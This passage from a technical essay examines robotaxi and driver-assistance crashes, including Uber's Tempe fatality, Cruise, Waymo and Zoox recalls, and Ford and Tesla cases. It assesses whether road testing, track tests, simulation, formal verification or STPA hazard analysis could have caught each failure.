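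Waymo had a similar problem in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes them to incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. It does not describe the predicted path, but the software may have predicted that the pickup would follow directly behind the truck or travel in the direction its wheels were pointing.

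Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is plausible. The second collision shows that rarity offers a fleet limited protection, because every car running the same software is liable to make the same mistake about an unusual vehicle on the road.

In Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, a car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an approaching Zoox robotaxi and then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time to avoid a collision. Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and it kept its driverless cars off faster roads until it updated the software.

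Zoox had already recalled software for the opposite error. Zoox reported that in April 2024, one of its test vehicles in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it and was hit from behind by a motorcycle. In its hard-braking investigation, NHTSA counted four collisions to which Zoox vehicles had contributed. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Overconfidence that another road user will enter the car's path can therefore cause a false alarm as well as a miss.

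### Objects the software gave too little weight

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the perception system had given this kind of object a low "damage score". The report does not define the score. It presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do, so that the car doesn't have to brake for a plastic bag or a few leaves.

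The car had detected the pole but treated hitting it as acceptable. The map should have provided a second safeguard by marking a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, but the edge was missing. Waymo updated the software's response to poles and added the missing edges to the map. The map change protects only against permanent objects that somebody has mapped, so the software change matters more for temporary ones.

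Eight days before the pole collision, NHTSA had opened an investigation of Waymo, partly because of collisions with gates and chains. It cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told it about nine more, none of which caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". This leaves open whether the car missed a thin chain or detected it and judged it harmless, and the answer may differ between collisions. By late December 2024, all Waymo's cars had new software, which Waymo said had significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. This was a more cautious claim than Cruise's assertion that its bus collision would not recur.

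The school bus recall involved a more complicated misjudgement. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and should move.

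The feature did not cause this behaviour until a software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions made the software more likely to classify the car as blocking a bus, and the older feature then made the car drive away. The car had recognised the bus, and getting out of a bus's way is usually sensible, but the rule for school buses should have taken priority.

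Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and by November 17 it had changed the software so that staying stopped took priority. The fix may have been incomplete. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents behind NHTSA's new inquiry happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

### Floods, smoke and closed roads

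On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through and slowed down, but drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the detection as adequate but the response as inadequate. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, which narrowed the operational design domain while its engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

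That June, a Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might fail to detect such smoke at all, and Zoox updated it to improve detection. Better detection would have changed little at the flooded road, because the Waymo car had already identified the water as a possible danger.

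Waymo's problems with freeway construction involved both kinds of failure. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active work zone. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software in these seven cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The report does not specify how many of the cars made each error.

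Waymo's remedy improved recognition, ranked construction zones higher among hazards, made cars slow down when they might be in one, and gave remote staff more ability to help. Freeway service began to resume on June 25. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that in November, days after California barred its robotaxis from freeways, Waymo filed another recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. It filed a second recall at the same time over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of affected vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

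## Would testing have found these failures?

Developers test automated driving in three main ways. They drive on public roads and record what goes wrong, stage chosen situations on a track or in simulation, and run recorded sensor data through new software to see what it would have done. By the standard in the first section, a test catches a failure only if it covers the relevant situation, has a criterion that the system's behaviour violates, and leads someone to act in time. The first condition was the easiest to meet, because someone could have staged the situations behind most of these crashes beforehand, and in one case a regulator already had.

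### Road miles and the rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

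Under the rule of three, *N* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*.

Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash, according to the NTSB, and the company's records since September 2016 list no earlier case of a car hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, this shows only that the system hit pedestrians on fewer than one trip in 17,000. If every trip covered the full 11.2 miles, that limit is one pedestrian per 190,000 miles, which would be a very poor record for a human driver. To show that a system kills no more than one person per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on US roads, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death, and start again after any software change that might affect the result.

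Even this overstates how informative the 50,000 laps were, because most of them contained nothing like the fatal encounter. Suppose that a car met a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night on one lap in 10,000. The fleet would then have had five relevant trials, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*N* is too rough for so few trials.) The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but such encounters surely made up a tiny fraction of the laps.

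On a test track, engineers can repeat any situation they can describe. Sixty runs without a failure put the failure rate in that situation below 5%, and a system that fails half the time has about one chance in a thousand of getting through ten runs. Staging scenarios is therefore a much better way than accumulating miles to find a rare failure that somebody can describe in advance. Driving on public roads is still useful for finding situations that nobody thought to stage.

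### Uber's earlier incidents

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped car. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining incident, the car hit a bent bollard while driving itself. The bollard stuck out of a bicycle lane into the car's path.

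An engineer investigating the bollard incident would probably have improved how the car passed fixed objects at the edge of the lane, which has little to do with predicting where a walking person will go. The incident looks like a warning in hindsight because of how Uber's software treated objects labelled "other". It ignored them unless they were directly in its path, and at Tempe it planned to steer around one that was partly in its lane. The software may well have given the bent bollard the same label, but the NTSB does not report how it was labelled.

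The 25 rear-end crashes may even have been misleading. Needless braking makes a collision from behind more likely, so these crashes would tend to support Uber's worry about false alarms. But their causes are not public, and drivers also run into cars waiting at red lights.

Drives that ended harmlessly probably contained better warnings. Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company regularly reviewed segments of its recorded video. If reviewers had searched the logs of those encounters for people whose labels kept changing, they might well have found the fault before anyone was hurt. Reviewers who looked only for collisions and hard braking would have missed those encounters.

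### A crossing on the test track

Uber had a test track in Pittsburgh with moving mannequins. Business Insider's *Uber built a fake city in Pittsburgh with roaming mannequins*, published before the crash, reported that cars could not leave the track until they had passed tests such as braking for a mannequin that darted out in front. Uber also trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers. It therefore had the equipment to test how its cars responded to jaywalkers and had anticipated the situation, though mainly as something for the operator to handle.

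It is unclear how strict the tests were. According to Macrae, new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests, which suggests that not every release had to be tested with the mannequin.

A car could also brake for the mannequin and still have the fault that killed Elaine Herzberg. A mannequin that darts out is in the car's path almost at once, and the software did respond to objects directly in its path, whatever their label. A mannequin without a bicycle might also keep the label "pedestrian" throughout, and the software could then predict its path from its speed. To expose the fault, the test would have needed a mannequin pushing a bicycle, starting a couple of lanes away and moving steadily for five seconds or more as the car approached at 45 mph. Darkness was probably the least important condition because, according to the log, all but the first label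 came from the lidar, which works equally well at night.

A staged crossing might not have reproduced the unstable labels every time, since they may have depended on details such as the angle of the bicycle. But if they had led to a collision in only one run in five, ten runs would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one collision with the dummy, which is a failure by any sensible criterion.

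The third condition is more doubtful. Uber had designed the software without a crossing goal for jaywalkers and relied on the operator to cover such gaps. After a failed run, its engineers might have rewritten the prediction rules, as they did within nine months of the crash, or told operators to watch for people with bicycles. A staged crossing would very probably have found the fault, but it is unclear whether Uber would have fixed it before testing on public roads.

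### Uber's replay

Replay testing uses real sensor data, including its noise, and engineers can repeat the same test on each new version of the software. The main weakness is that the recording does not change in response to the car's actions. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car would be in a different place, and the recording would no longer match what its sensors would detect. Engineers then have to simulate the rest.

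When Uber replayed the Tempe data, the company's September 2018 software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking with more than four seconds left. At four seconds the SUV was about 78 metres away, so steady braking of roughly 2.5 m/s², about a third of the maximum the system allowed, would have stopped it in time.

The replay still covers only one encounter, which Uber chose and ran itself after its engineers had had months to study it. Software that passes this case could still fail with a slower pedestrian or a shopping cart. The replay also can't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily. To measure that, Uber would have had to run the software on recordings of ordinary drives at 45 mph and count the false alarms.

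Volvo simulated how the SUV's own emergency braking would have responded to the crossing. Its engineers created 20 versions with different walking speeds and crossing angles, and not all of them had the same outcome. The model assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it could not have revealed an unstable label.

### Simulations that search for failures

Twenty versions cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. If engineers try ten values for each of five variables, such as walking speed, crossing angle, starting time, the car's speed and the position of the bicycle, they get 100,000 combinations. At one minute per run, a single computer would need about 69 days to run them all.

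Search-based simulation is meant to find the failures sooner. Engineers choose how to score each run, such as by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. An algorithm simulates a few versions of a scenario, keeps those with the smallest gaps, alters them slightly and runs them again, until it finds a collision or runs out of time.

The geometry of the Tempe crash shows how the score guides the search. Herzberg had 5.6 seconds to walk about nine metres to the middle of the SUV's lane. If the SUV is two metres wide and its software never reacts, someone walking at 1.0 metres per second would be about 2.4 metres from the side of the SUV as it passed. At 1.2 metres per second, the gap would be 1.3 metres. Faster walking reduces the gap, so the algorithm tries higher speeds and finds a collision by 1.5 metres per second. Anyone could do this one-variable search by hand, but the method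 becomes useful when many variables interact.

The search also needs a clear definition of failure. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that testers have to specify when a violation is meaningful. Otherwise the algorithm will soon place a pedestrian one metre in front of the bumper, where no car could stop. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest searching recorded perception data for violations and reproducing them in simulation, which would suit an archive like Uber's.

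A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulated perception always labels a person correctly, the search will never reproduce the Tempe failure, so engineers must either generate realistic sensor data or insert labelling errors deliberately. The algorithm also varies only what engineers set it to vary. It can adjust a pedestrian's speed, but it will not introduce a pickup being towed backwards unless they have included that possibility.

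### Verdicts on staged and simulated tests

The table applies the three conditions to tests that somebody could have run before each crash.

| Crash | Could testers have staged it? | Was there a criterion to violate? | Would the result have led to action in time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes | Yes, hitting the dummy | Doubtful | Would probably have found the fault; open whether Uber would have fixed it |
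| Williston | Yes | No | No | Would not have caught it |
| Delray Beach | Yes, and NHTSA had | No | No | Did not catch it |
| San Antonio | Yes | Only the owner's manual | Unlikely | Would have confirmed a known limitation |
| Philadelphia | Yes, with difficulty | Only the owner's manual | Unlikely | Would have confirmed a known limitation |
| Culver City | Mostly | Unclear | Unclear | Open |
| Mountain View | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Open |
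| Cruise, first impact | Only with unusual foresight | Yes, hitting the dummy | Unclear | Probably would not have caught it |
| Cruise, dragging | Yes | No | No | Would not have caught it under Cruise's rules |
| Waymo, school buses | Yes | Yes, traffic law | Unclear | Probably would have caught it, if the test ran long enough |

### Crossing trucks

Before the Delray Beach crash, NHTSA had tested an earlier Tesla system with a dummy car crossing the vehicle's path and published the poor result. No requirement covered crossing traffic, so the car's behaviour did not count as a failure and the test had no effect.

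Euro NCAP (the European New Car Assessment Programme) rates new cars for safety. Its protocol for emergency braking between cars now lists crashes with crossing vehicles at junctions among the common collisions that the technology addresses. The US braking standard that takes effect in 2029 is narrower. The NTSB describes the standard's vehicle tests as based on three rear-end situations, in which the car ahead is stopped, moving slowly or braking, so a car could meet the standard and still drive under a crossing trailer.

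Even a test with a crossing car may not show whether a system would detect a crossing truck. The side of a trailer has open space beneath it and a very different outline from a car's, and Tesla's supplier had trained the Williston car's vision system on the rear ends of vehicles.

### Stationary cars and the cut-out test

The NTSB judged that the Ford crashes were beyond current test protocols because the emergency-braking tests it reviewed used much lower speeds. In April 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, raised the top speed in its emergency-braking test with a stopped car from 25 to 43 mph. The new top speed is still about 30 mph below that of either Ford.

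But Euro NCAP also rates highway assistance systems, under a separate protocol with higher speeds. This protocol tests cruise control against a stationary car at 70 to 130 km/h (43 to 81 mph) on straight and curved roads (Euro NCAP, 2024). Both Ford crashes happened at speeds within that range, although the listed scenarios vary in speed and road shape, not lighting.

The protocol also includes a cut-out, in which the car ahead changes lanes to reveal a stopped one. The car under test has its cruise control set to 70 or 90 km/h and follows a lead car travelling 20 km/h below that setting. The lead car starts to change lanes three seconds before it would hit the stationary car. The test resembles the crash in Culver City and, at a lower speed, possibly the one in Philadelphia.

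The NTSB describes the revealed car as moving, which appears to be a misreading, perhaps because the protocol's summary lists the lead car's speed in the column for targets. The instructions in both the 2024 version and Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) call the revealed car stationary. The test isn't new. Humanetics' *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), an overview by a maker of test equipment, already lists a cut-out with a target at 0 km/h.

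Euro NCAP had tested a Mach-E in such situations more than two years before the crashes. Euro NCAP's *Ford Mustang Mach-E* (2021) reports that the cruise control avoided a collision in most scenarios but that the car needed emergency braking in "the more critical stopped vehicle, cut-in and cut-out tests". The NTSB states that Euro NCAP never ran the cut-out tests in its 2024 protocol on a Mach-E, which is consistent with the 2021 test having used an earlier version. The tested car was a European model with Co-Pilot360, not hands-free BlueCruise, so the results do not apply exactly to the crashes. Still, the published results showed that the Mach-E's cruise control could not always deal with a stopped car by itself.

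The finding had little effect on the car's rating. Euro NCAP's *Auto-Off* (2021) reported an overall grade of "Good" for the Mach-E's assistance system, behind only one of the seven cars in that round. In the 2026 protocol, stationary cars account for two of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, and the cut-out between cars accounts for one. A score that combines many abilities can help buyers but still hide the one weakness that matters in a particular crash.

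The laboratory also relies on the manufacturer's predictions. For stationary cars, it tests the highest speed at which the maker expects the cruise control to avoid a collision, the highest at which it expects a partial slowdown, and one random speed. It skips speeds for which the maker has predicted the lowest result in the emergency-braking tests. This saves time and dummy cars, but the worst results may be the maker's predictions rather than measurements.

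Ford could easily have predicted the result at San Antonio. It had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at highway speeds, and it did not expect emergency braking to work at those speeds at night. A track test at 75 mph would most likely have ended in a collision with the dummy car, which would only have confirmed a limitation Ford knew about. The owner's manual said that emergency braking worked up to the car's maximum speed, but also warned of limits at night. The result could be read as a violation of the first statement, but Ford had already chosen to sell the system with this weakness.

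The same applies to the Philadelphia crash, where testers would have had to combine a curve, darkness, a speed of 71 mph and perhaps a cut-out. Euro NCAP runs its curve and cut-out tests separately.

Testing can still matter when the maker already knows how its system performs, because buyers and regulators may not. Euro NCAP rated the BYD Atto 3's assistance system "Not Recommended", partly because its cruise control performed poorly against stationary vehicles. A grade like that gives the company a commercial reason to improve the system, which the Mach-E's "Good" grade did not give Ford.

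It is harder to judge whether testing would have found the Culver City failure. A slow cut-out test would have covered most of the situation, but the stopped vehicle was a diagonally parked fire truck, whose shape may have delayed classification. A car could pass the test with an ordinary dummy car and still fail with the truck. Mountain View is also hard to judge. Testers could have staged a lane that splits around a crash cushion, but the public record does not show whether Tesla had such a test or what result it would have accepted.

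### Robotaxis

Few test planners would have thought of the first part of the Cruise crash, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. Road testing would hardly have helped either. Cruise's own estimate was that its cars would have, at worst, one crash with a risk of serious injury per 10 million miles. Confirming even that rate would have taken 30 million miles without such a crash, nearly six times what the cars had driven.

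The dragging is different because a car hitting a person is an obvious situation to stage. A test in which the car hit a dummy squarely from the front would probably have passed, since the software responded to a frontal impact with an emergency stop. Tests with the dummy at other positions would have shown the car classifying the collision as a side impact and pulling over. Cruise had designed it to do that, so the tests would have recorded this as correct behaviour unless Cruise had first decided that a car must stay put after hitting a pedestrian.

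Some of the vehicles that robotaxis misjudged were easier to foresee than others. San Francisco runs articulated buses every day, and a simulation could easily include one whose rear section hides the front. The public record does not show whether Cruise had simulated this. Testers are much less likely to think of a pickup towed backwards at an angle. Waymo could have tested new software on a replay of the first collision with the pickup, but the second collision happened within minutes, too soon for a replay to lead to a fix.

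Waymo's failures around school buses should have been the easiest to catch. The law specifies what a driver must do, and a software release in August 2025 introduced the faulty behaviour. Regression testing, which repeats old scenarios with every new release, is meant to find such changes. The cars slowed or stopped at first and drove on only later, so the test scenario would have had to continue until the bus switched off its signals. A scenario that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass.

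Waymo has not published its test scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had no such test, ended it too soon or used a simulated bus that did not trigger the fault. The incidents after the update suggest that its tests of the fix also missed something.

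## Would formal methods have found them?

A test covers only the situations that somebody stages, so Uber's software could have passed every test with an ordinary mannequin and still had the fault that appeared with a person pushing a bicycle. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody thought of, but somebody must first write down exactly what the system must do.

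Engineers can use formal methods to try to prove that an automated vehicle's neural network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, or that the conventional code for tracking and planning meets its specification. They can also check the list of objects that perception produces against a logical requirement. Research on verifying the networks gets a lot of attention, but it is the least relevant to these crashes.

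### Small changes to an image

Suppose that a network *f* labels an image *x*₀ correctly. A typical verification tool tries to prove

$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x_0)$$

In words, no image gets a different label if each of its pixel values is within ε of the original.

There are far too many such images to test individually, so the tools work with ranges. For example, if a neuron outputs max(0, 2*a* − *b*), with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool calculates ranges like this through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. The winner of the field's 2026 competition uses a refined version of this approach.

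Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The competition's object-detection task uses 52-by-52-pixel images and a much reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector. Even the tiny image that investigators recovered from the Ford in Philadelphia had seven times as many pixels. Another task covers a more realistic kind of change than pixel noise, but its images are handwritten digits, slanted by a second network.

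The method's size limits may well ease with time. The bigger problem is that a proof about small pixel changes is only useful for an image the network already gets right. In Philadelphia, the camera software recognised no threat at any point in the recording, so there was no correct result to start from. At Williston, the supplier had trained the vision system on the rear ends of vehicles, and the side of a trailer differs from a rear end by much more than a few pixels.

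The Tempe crash comes closest to the kind of failure that proofs about small pixel changes address, because the system kept changing its label for one person, Elaine Herzberg. But nearly all those labels came from lidar, and the scene changed a lot between them. In a tenth of a second, the SUV moved two metres closer to Herzberg and she moved 16 centimetres sideways. These proofs don't address any of the remaining causes, most of which were outside the networks, such as Ford's 65 mph rule and Cruise's response to a side impact.

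Some newer work looks at image changes that a moving camera would encounter. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, the distortions in how a flat surface appears when the viewpoint changes. *Hermes' Seal* (2026) uses "formal verification of object detection" in a different sense, to mean that a vehicle proves cryptographically that its model reached a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of images and found every object marked as safety-critical. The proof is a trustworthy record that the model passed the test, but the value of that test depends on the choice of images.

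Network proofs become more useful when the inputs are physical quantities. One of the competition's older tasks involves networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write requirements about the encounter itself. The same approach might work for a learned path predictor that takes positions and speeds, though the public record does not show whether Uber's predictor was learned.

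### A requirement that Uber's code would have failed

Formal methods have a much better record with conventional code. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its developers proved that roughly 10,000 lines of C match their specification. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with software that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) reports that the engineers had a proof that this software matched its specification, but relied partly on randomised tests to show that it would not crash or use too much memory.

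The part of Uber's software that stored an object's past positions would have been a good target. A sensible requirement for it is that when an object's label changes, the software must keep using the positions it has already recorded for that object. Let *c*ᵢ(*t*) be the label of object *i* at step *t*, and *H*ᵢ(*t*) the set of recorded positions from which the software predicts its path. Then

$$\forall i,t:\quad c_i(t+1)\neq c_i(t)\ \Rightarrow\ H_i(t)\subseteq H_i(t+1)$$

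A real system would let positions expire after some seconds, which needs a small addition. The definition of *H* matters more, because if *H* meant the positions held in memory, software that stored the history and then ignored it would pass.

To prove the requirement, an engineer has to show that code which can change a label never removes anything from *H*. The proof doesn't need a model of how pedestrians appear in lidar data. It can allow the classifier to output any label at any time, so it covers a person with a bicycle even if nobody thought of that case.

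Uber's software would have failed this requirement. If it had met the requirement, it would have kept 2.6 seconds of lidar positions when it changed Herzberg's label to "bicycle". She had walked about four metres sideways in that time.

But it was doing what its designers intended. The NTSB describes the reset as the way the system worked. Uber's written specification, if it had one for this, is not public. One that matched the design would read

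$$\forall i,t:\quad c_i(t+1)\neq c_i(t)\ \Rightarrow\ H_i(t+1)=\varnothing$$

where ∅ means that no earlier positions remain. A proof against this formula would have succeeded. It would also have been correct, since a proof can establish only that software meets its specification, and here the specification was wrong. Uber's fix after the crash amounts to replacing the second formula with the first.

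Another weakness of proofs about a whole vehicle is that they depend on an assumption about how often perception is wrong. An engineer might assume, for example, that no label stays wrong for more than half a second. At Tempe the system never applied the label "pedestrian", so a guarantee based on that assumption would not have covered the crash. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) criticise such rigid assumptions and propose checking them against data as part of the verification. They tested their method on an artificial model of perception and on "mountain car", a standard toy problem, both far simpler than driving on a street at night.

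### Checking the labels over time

Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a reason for developing Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a language for stating what a perception system's output should look like. The input is a series of frames, each listing the reported objects with an identity number, a label, a confidence and a box around the object. Many requirements can be checked without knowing the correct output, because the logic can check whether the system's output is consistent with itself.

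Their first example is that a new object must get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. With slightly simplified names, the formula is

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\Big(\big(C(a)=0\Rightarrow\psi_1\big)\wedge\big(C(a)>0\Rightarrow\psi_2\big)\Big)$$

$$\psi_1=\Diamond\big(\tau-x\le 1\ \wedge\ F-x\ge 1\ \wedge\ \Box\,\exists b.(b=a\wedge C(b)>0)\big)$$

$$\psi_2=\Box\,\forall b.\big((F-x\ge 1\wedge b=a)\Rightarrow C(b)=C(a)\big)$$

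The box □ means "in every frame from here on" and the diamond ◇ means "in at least one frame from here on". *C* is an object's class, or 0 if it has none yet. The notation *a*@*x* selects an object *a* and stores the frame *x* in which it appeared, while τ and *F* are the current time and frame number. The first line applies ψ₁ to unclassified objects and ψ₂ to classified ones. ψ₁ requires an object to get a class within one second and keep it from then on, and ψ₂ requires an object to have the same class in every later frame.

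In the Tempe log, the lidar's first label was "other", which changed to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact. If "other" counts as a class, ψ₂ becomes false at that moment and stays false whatever later frames contain. This was three seconds before Uber's system detected an emergency. If the radar's first detection counts as the same object, ψ₂ becomes false sooner, 5.2 seconds before impact, when "vehicle" changed to "other".

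One could also treat "other" as no class at all, since it meant an unknown object. The change at 4.2 seconds is then just within the one-second limit, judging by the log's rounded times. The formula first fails when the label goes back to "other", between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact and so at least 1.5 seconds before the emergency.

All this assumes that the object keeps one identity number. Uber's software in effect treated a relabelled object as a new one. If it also gave the object a new number, each number would have had only one label, and the formula would have passed despite the fault it was meant to detect. To avoid this, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects whose boxes overlap between frames. Herzberg's boxes would have overlapped easily, because she moved much less than the length of her bicycle between scans. But their template also requires the two classes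 to agree, and a check for changing classes would have to drop that condition.

Systems that work well can also often fail the formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues illustrate this with six frames, covering a fifth of a second, from KITTI, a widely used collection of street recordings. The detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame, which violates the requirement. A developer who ran this check on every drive would probably get a large number of violations, most of them harmless. They suggest a looser version in which the label has to be right in only four frames out of five. The rapid label changes at Tempe might well have failed that version too, but the public log does not give the label for each frame.

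For Uber, the code requirement would have been more useful than the label requirement, because engineers can make software always keep an object's history. Nobody knows how to build a classifier that never changes a label, and a steady label would not have been enough by itself.

### How a computer evaluates the formula

The checking program breaks the formula into its smallest parts and fills in a table of true and false values, starting at the last frame and working backwards. This order is convenient because "always from here on" is true in a frame if the condition holds there and "always from here on" is true in the next frame. The program repeats this for each frame that the formula can refer back to and for each combination of objects.

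The computation needed to check a formula grows quickly with the number of objects and frames. With 24 objects in a frame, a formula that compares two objects has 576 combinations. In 200 frames there are about 20,000 ways to choose a remembered frame and a current one, so each part of the formula may need nearly 12 million evaluations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured 11.3 seconds for a similar formula on 200 frames. The slowest formula they tried, which compares the areas covered by boxes, took 63.5 seconds. In another experiment, with 25 frames and formulas that compare three objects, the time rose from 0.06 seconds with five objects to 20 seconds with 40.

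This is fast enough to search an archive like Uber's recorded drives. At ten frames per second, 200 frames cover 20 seconds of driving, so the 11-second check takes less time than the drive. A company can also divide the recordings among many computers.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also checked labels that people had made for the KITTI dataset. They required that if a confidently detected object disappears when it is not near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. Applying this to objects marked "largely occluded", they found inconsistencies in 17 of KITTI's 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, their program picked out three doubtful frames in under two seconds. Developers treat such labels as the truth when they train and test detectors, so a few errors can affect both the detectors and their test results.

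### Where the missing requirement could have come from

The Tempe formulas are easy to write in hindsight. The purpose of hazard analysis is to find such requirements before anyone gets hurt. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is meant for accidents in which every component does its job but the combination is still dangerous. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), the method can reveal flawed assumptions and missing design requirements.

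*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the STPA procedure. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might happen. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, is given when it does harm, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or stops too soon.

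At Tempe, the main unsafe action was the failure to brake. An analyst starting from "no braking while a person crosses" would ask why the software might predict that the person would stay out of the vehicle's path. That prediction depends on the person's label, presumed goal and past positions. Asking what happens when each of these is missing or wrong leads fairly directly to the cases where a jaywalker is assigned no goal and where the record of past positions is lost.

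Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, made this argument on a mailing list in November 2019. Driscoll (2019) quotes and answers his message in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*. Ladkin thought any hazard identification would have revealed that the categories had no place for pedestrians outside crosswalks, since pedestrians are well known to be among the most vulnerable road users. He thought it would also have revealed the problem with the reset. He was less critical of the one-second hold, which he thought the risk of false alarms could partly justify.

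Ladkin relied on a press account because the NTSB had not yet published its report, and he thought Uber's software lacked a category for such pedestrians when it actually lacked a goal for them. His argument works just as well for the missing goal.

But hindsight makes requirements look obvious. A design team in 2017 could have asked about wheelchairs, horses, dropped ladders and hundreds of other things, and after the crash people remember only the question that mattered. The reset may even have been reasonable. If software has been tracking a parked car and then reclassifies the object as a person stepping out from behind it, the old positions may belong to the car, not the person.

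This reply is weak for the missing goal, since Uber already trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers. Robohub's *almost every thing that went wrong in the uber fatality* points out that people will jaywalk and robocars need to handle it. It was written after the crash, but this was already clear before. The method was also available. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle a year before Tempe, although its worked example is a car that loses steering on a highway.

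The reply is stronger for the reset. A hazard analysis would have found it only if the analysts knew how the tracking code worked and examined the system at that level of detail. Competent analysts with enough time probably would have done so, but the record can't settle this. In any case, the NTSB judged Uber's risk assessment inadequate.

Hazard analysis can also miss things at a company that takes it seriously. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) praises STPA for finding dangerous interactions between components, and describes a special hazard analysis for the software that decides how the car behaves. The school bus failures five years later came from the kind of interaction that STPA is supposed to find, in which a new way of predicting intentions set off an older feature.

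Driscoll's answer to Ladkin was more radical. He asked why an automated car needs so many categories when there are only two kinds of object, those it must not hit and those it can, like a plastic bag. On this view, a requirement could do without labels and apply to any solid object: one of its predicted paths should continue its recent movement. This requirement would have covered even the second at Tempe in which the "bicycle" label was stable, but it would also make a car brake for many people who walk up to the kerb and stop. Driscoll admits that the two kinds of object are not always easy to tell apart either, since a streak of blowing snow can look like a hard drift.

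### Verdicts

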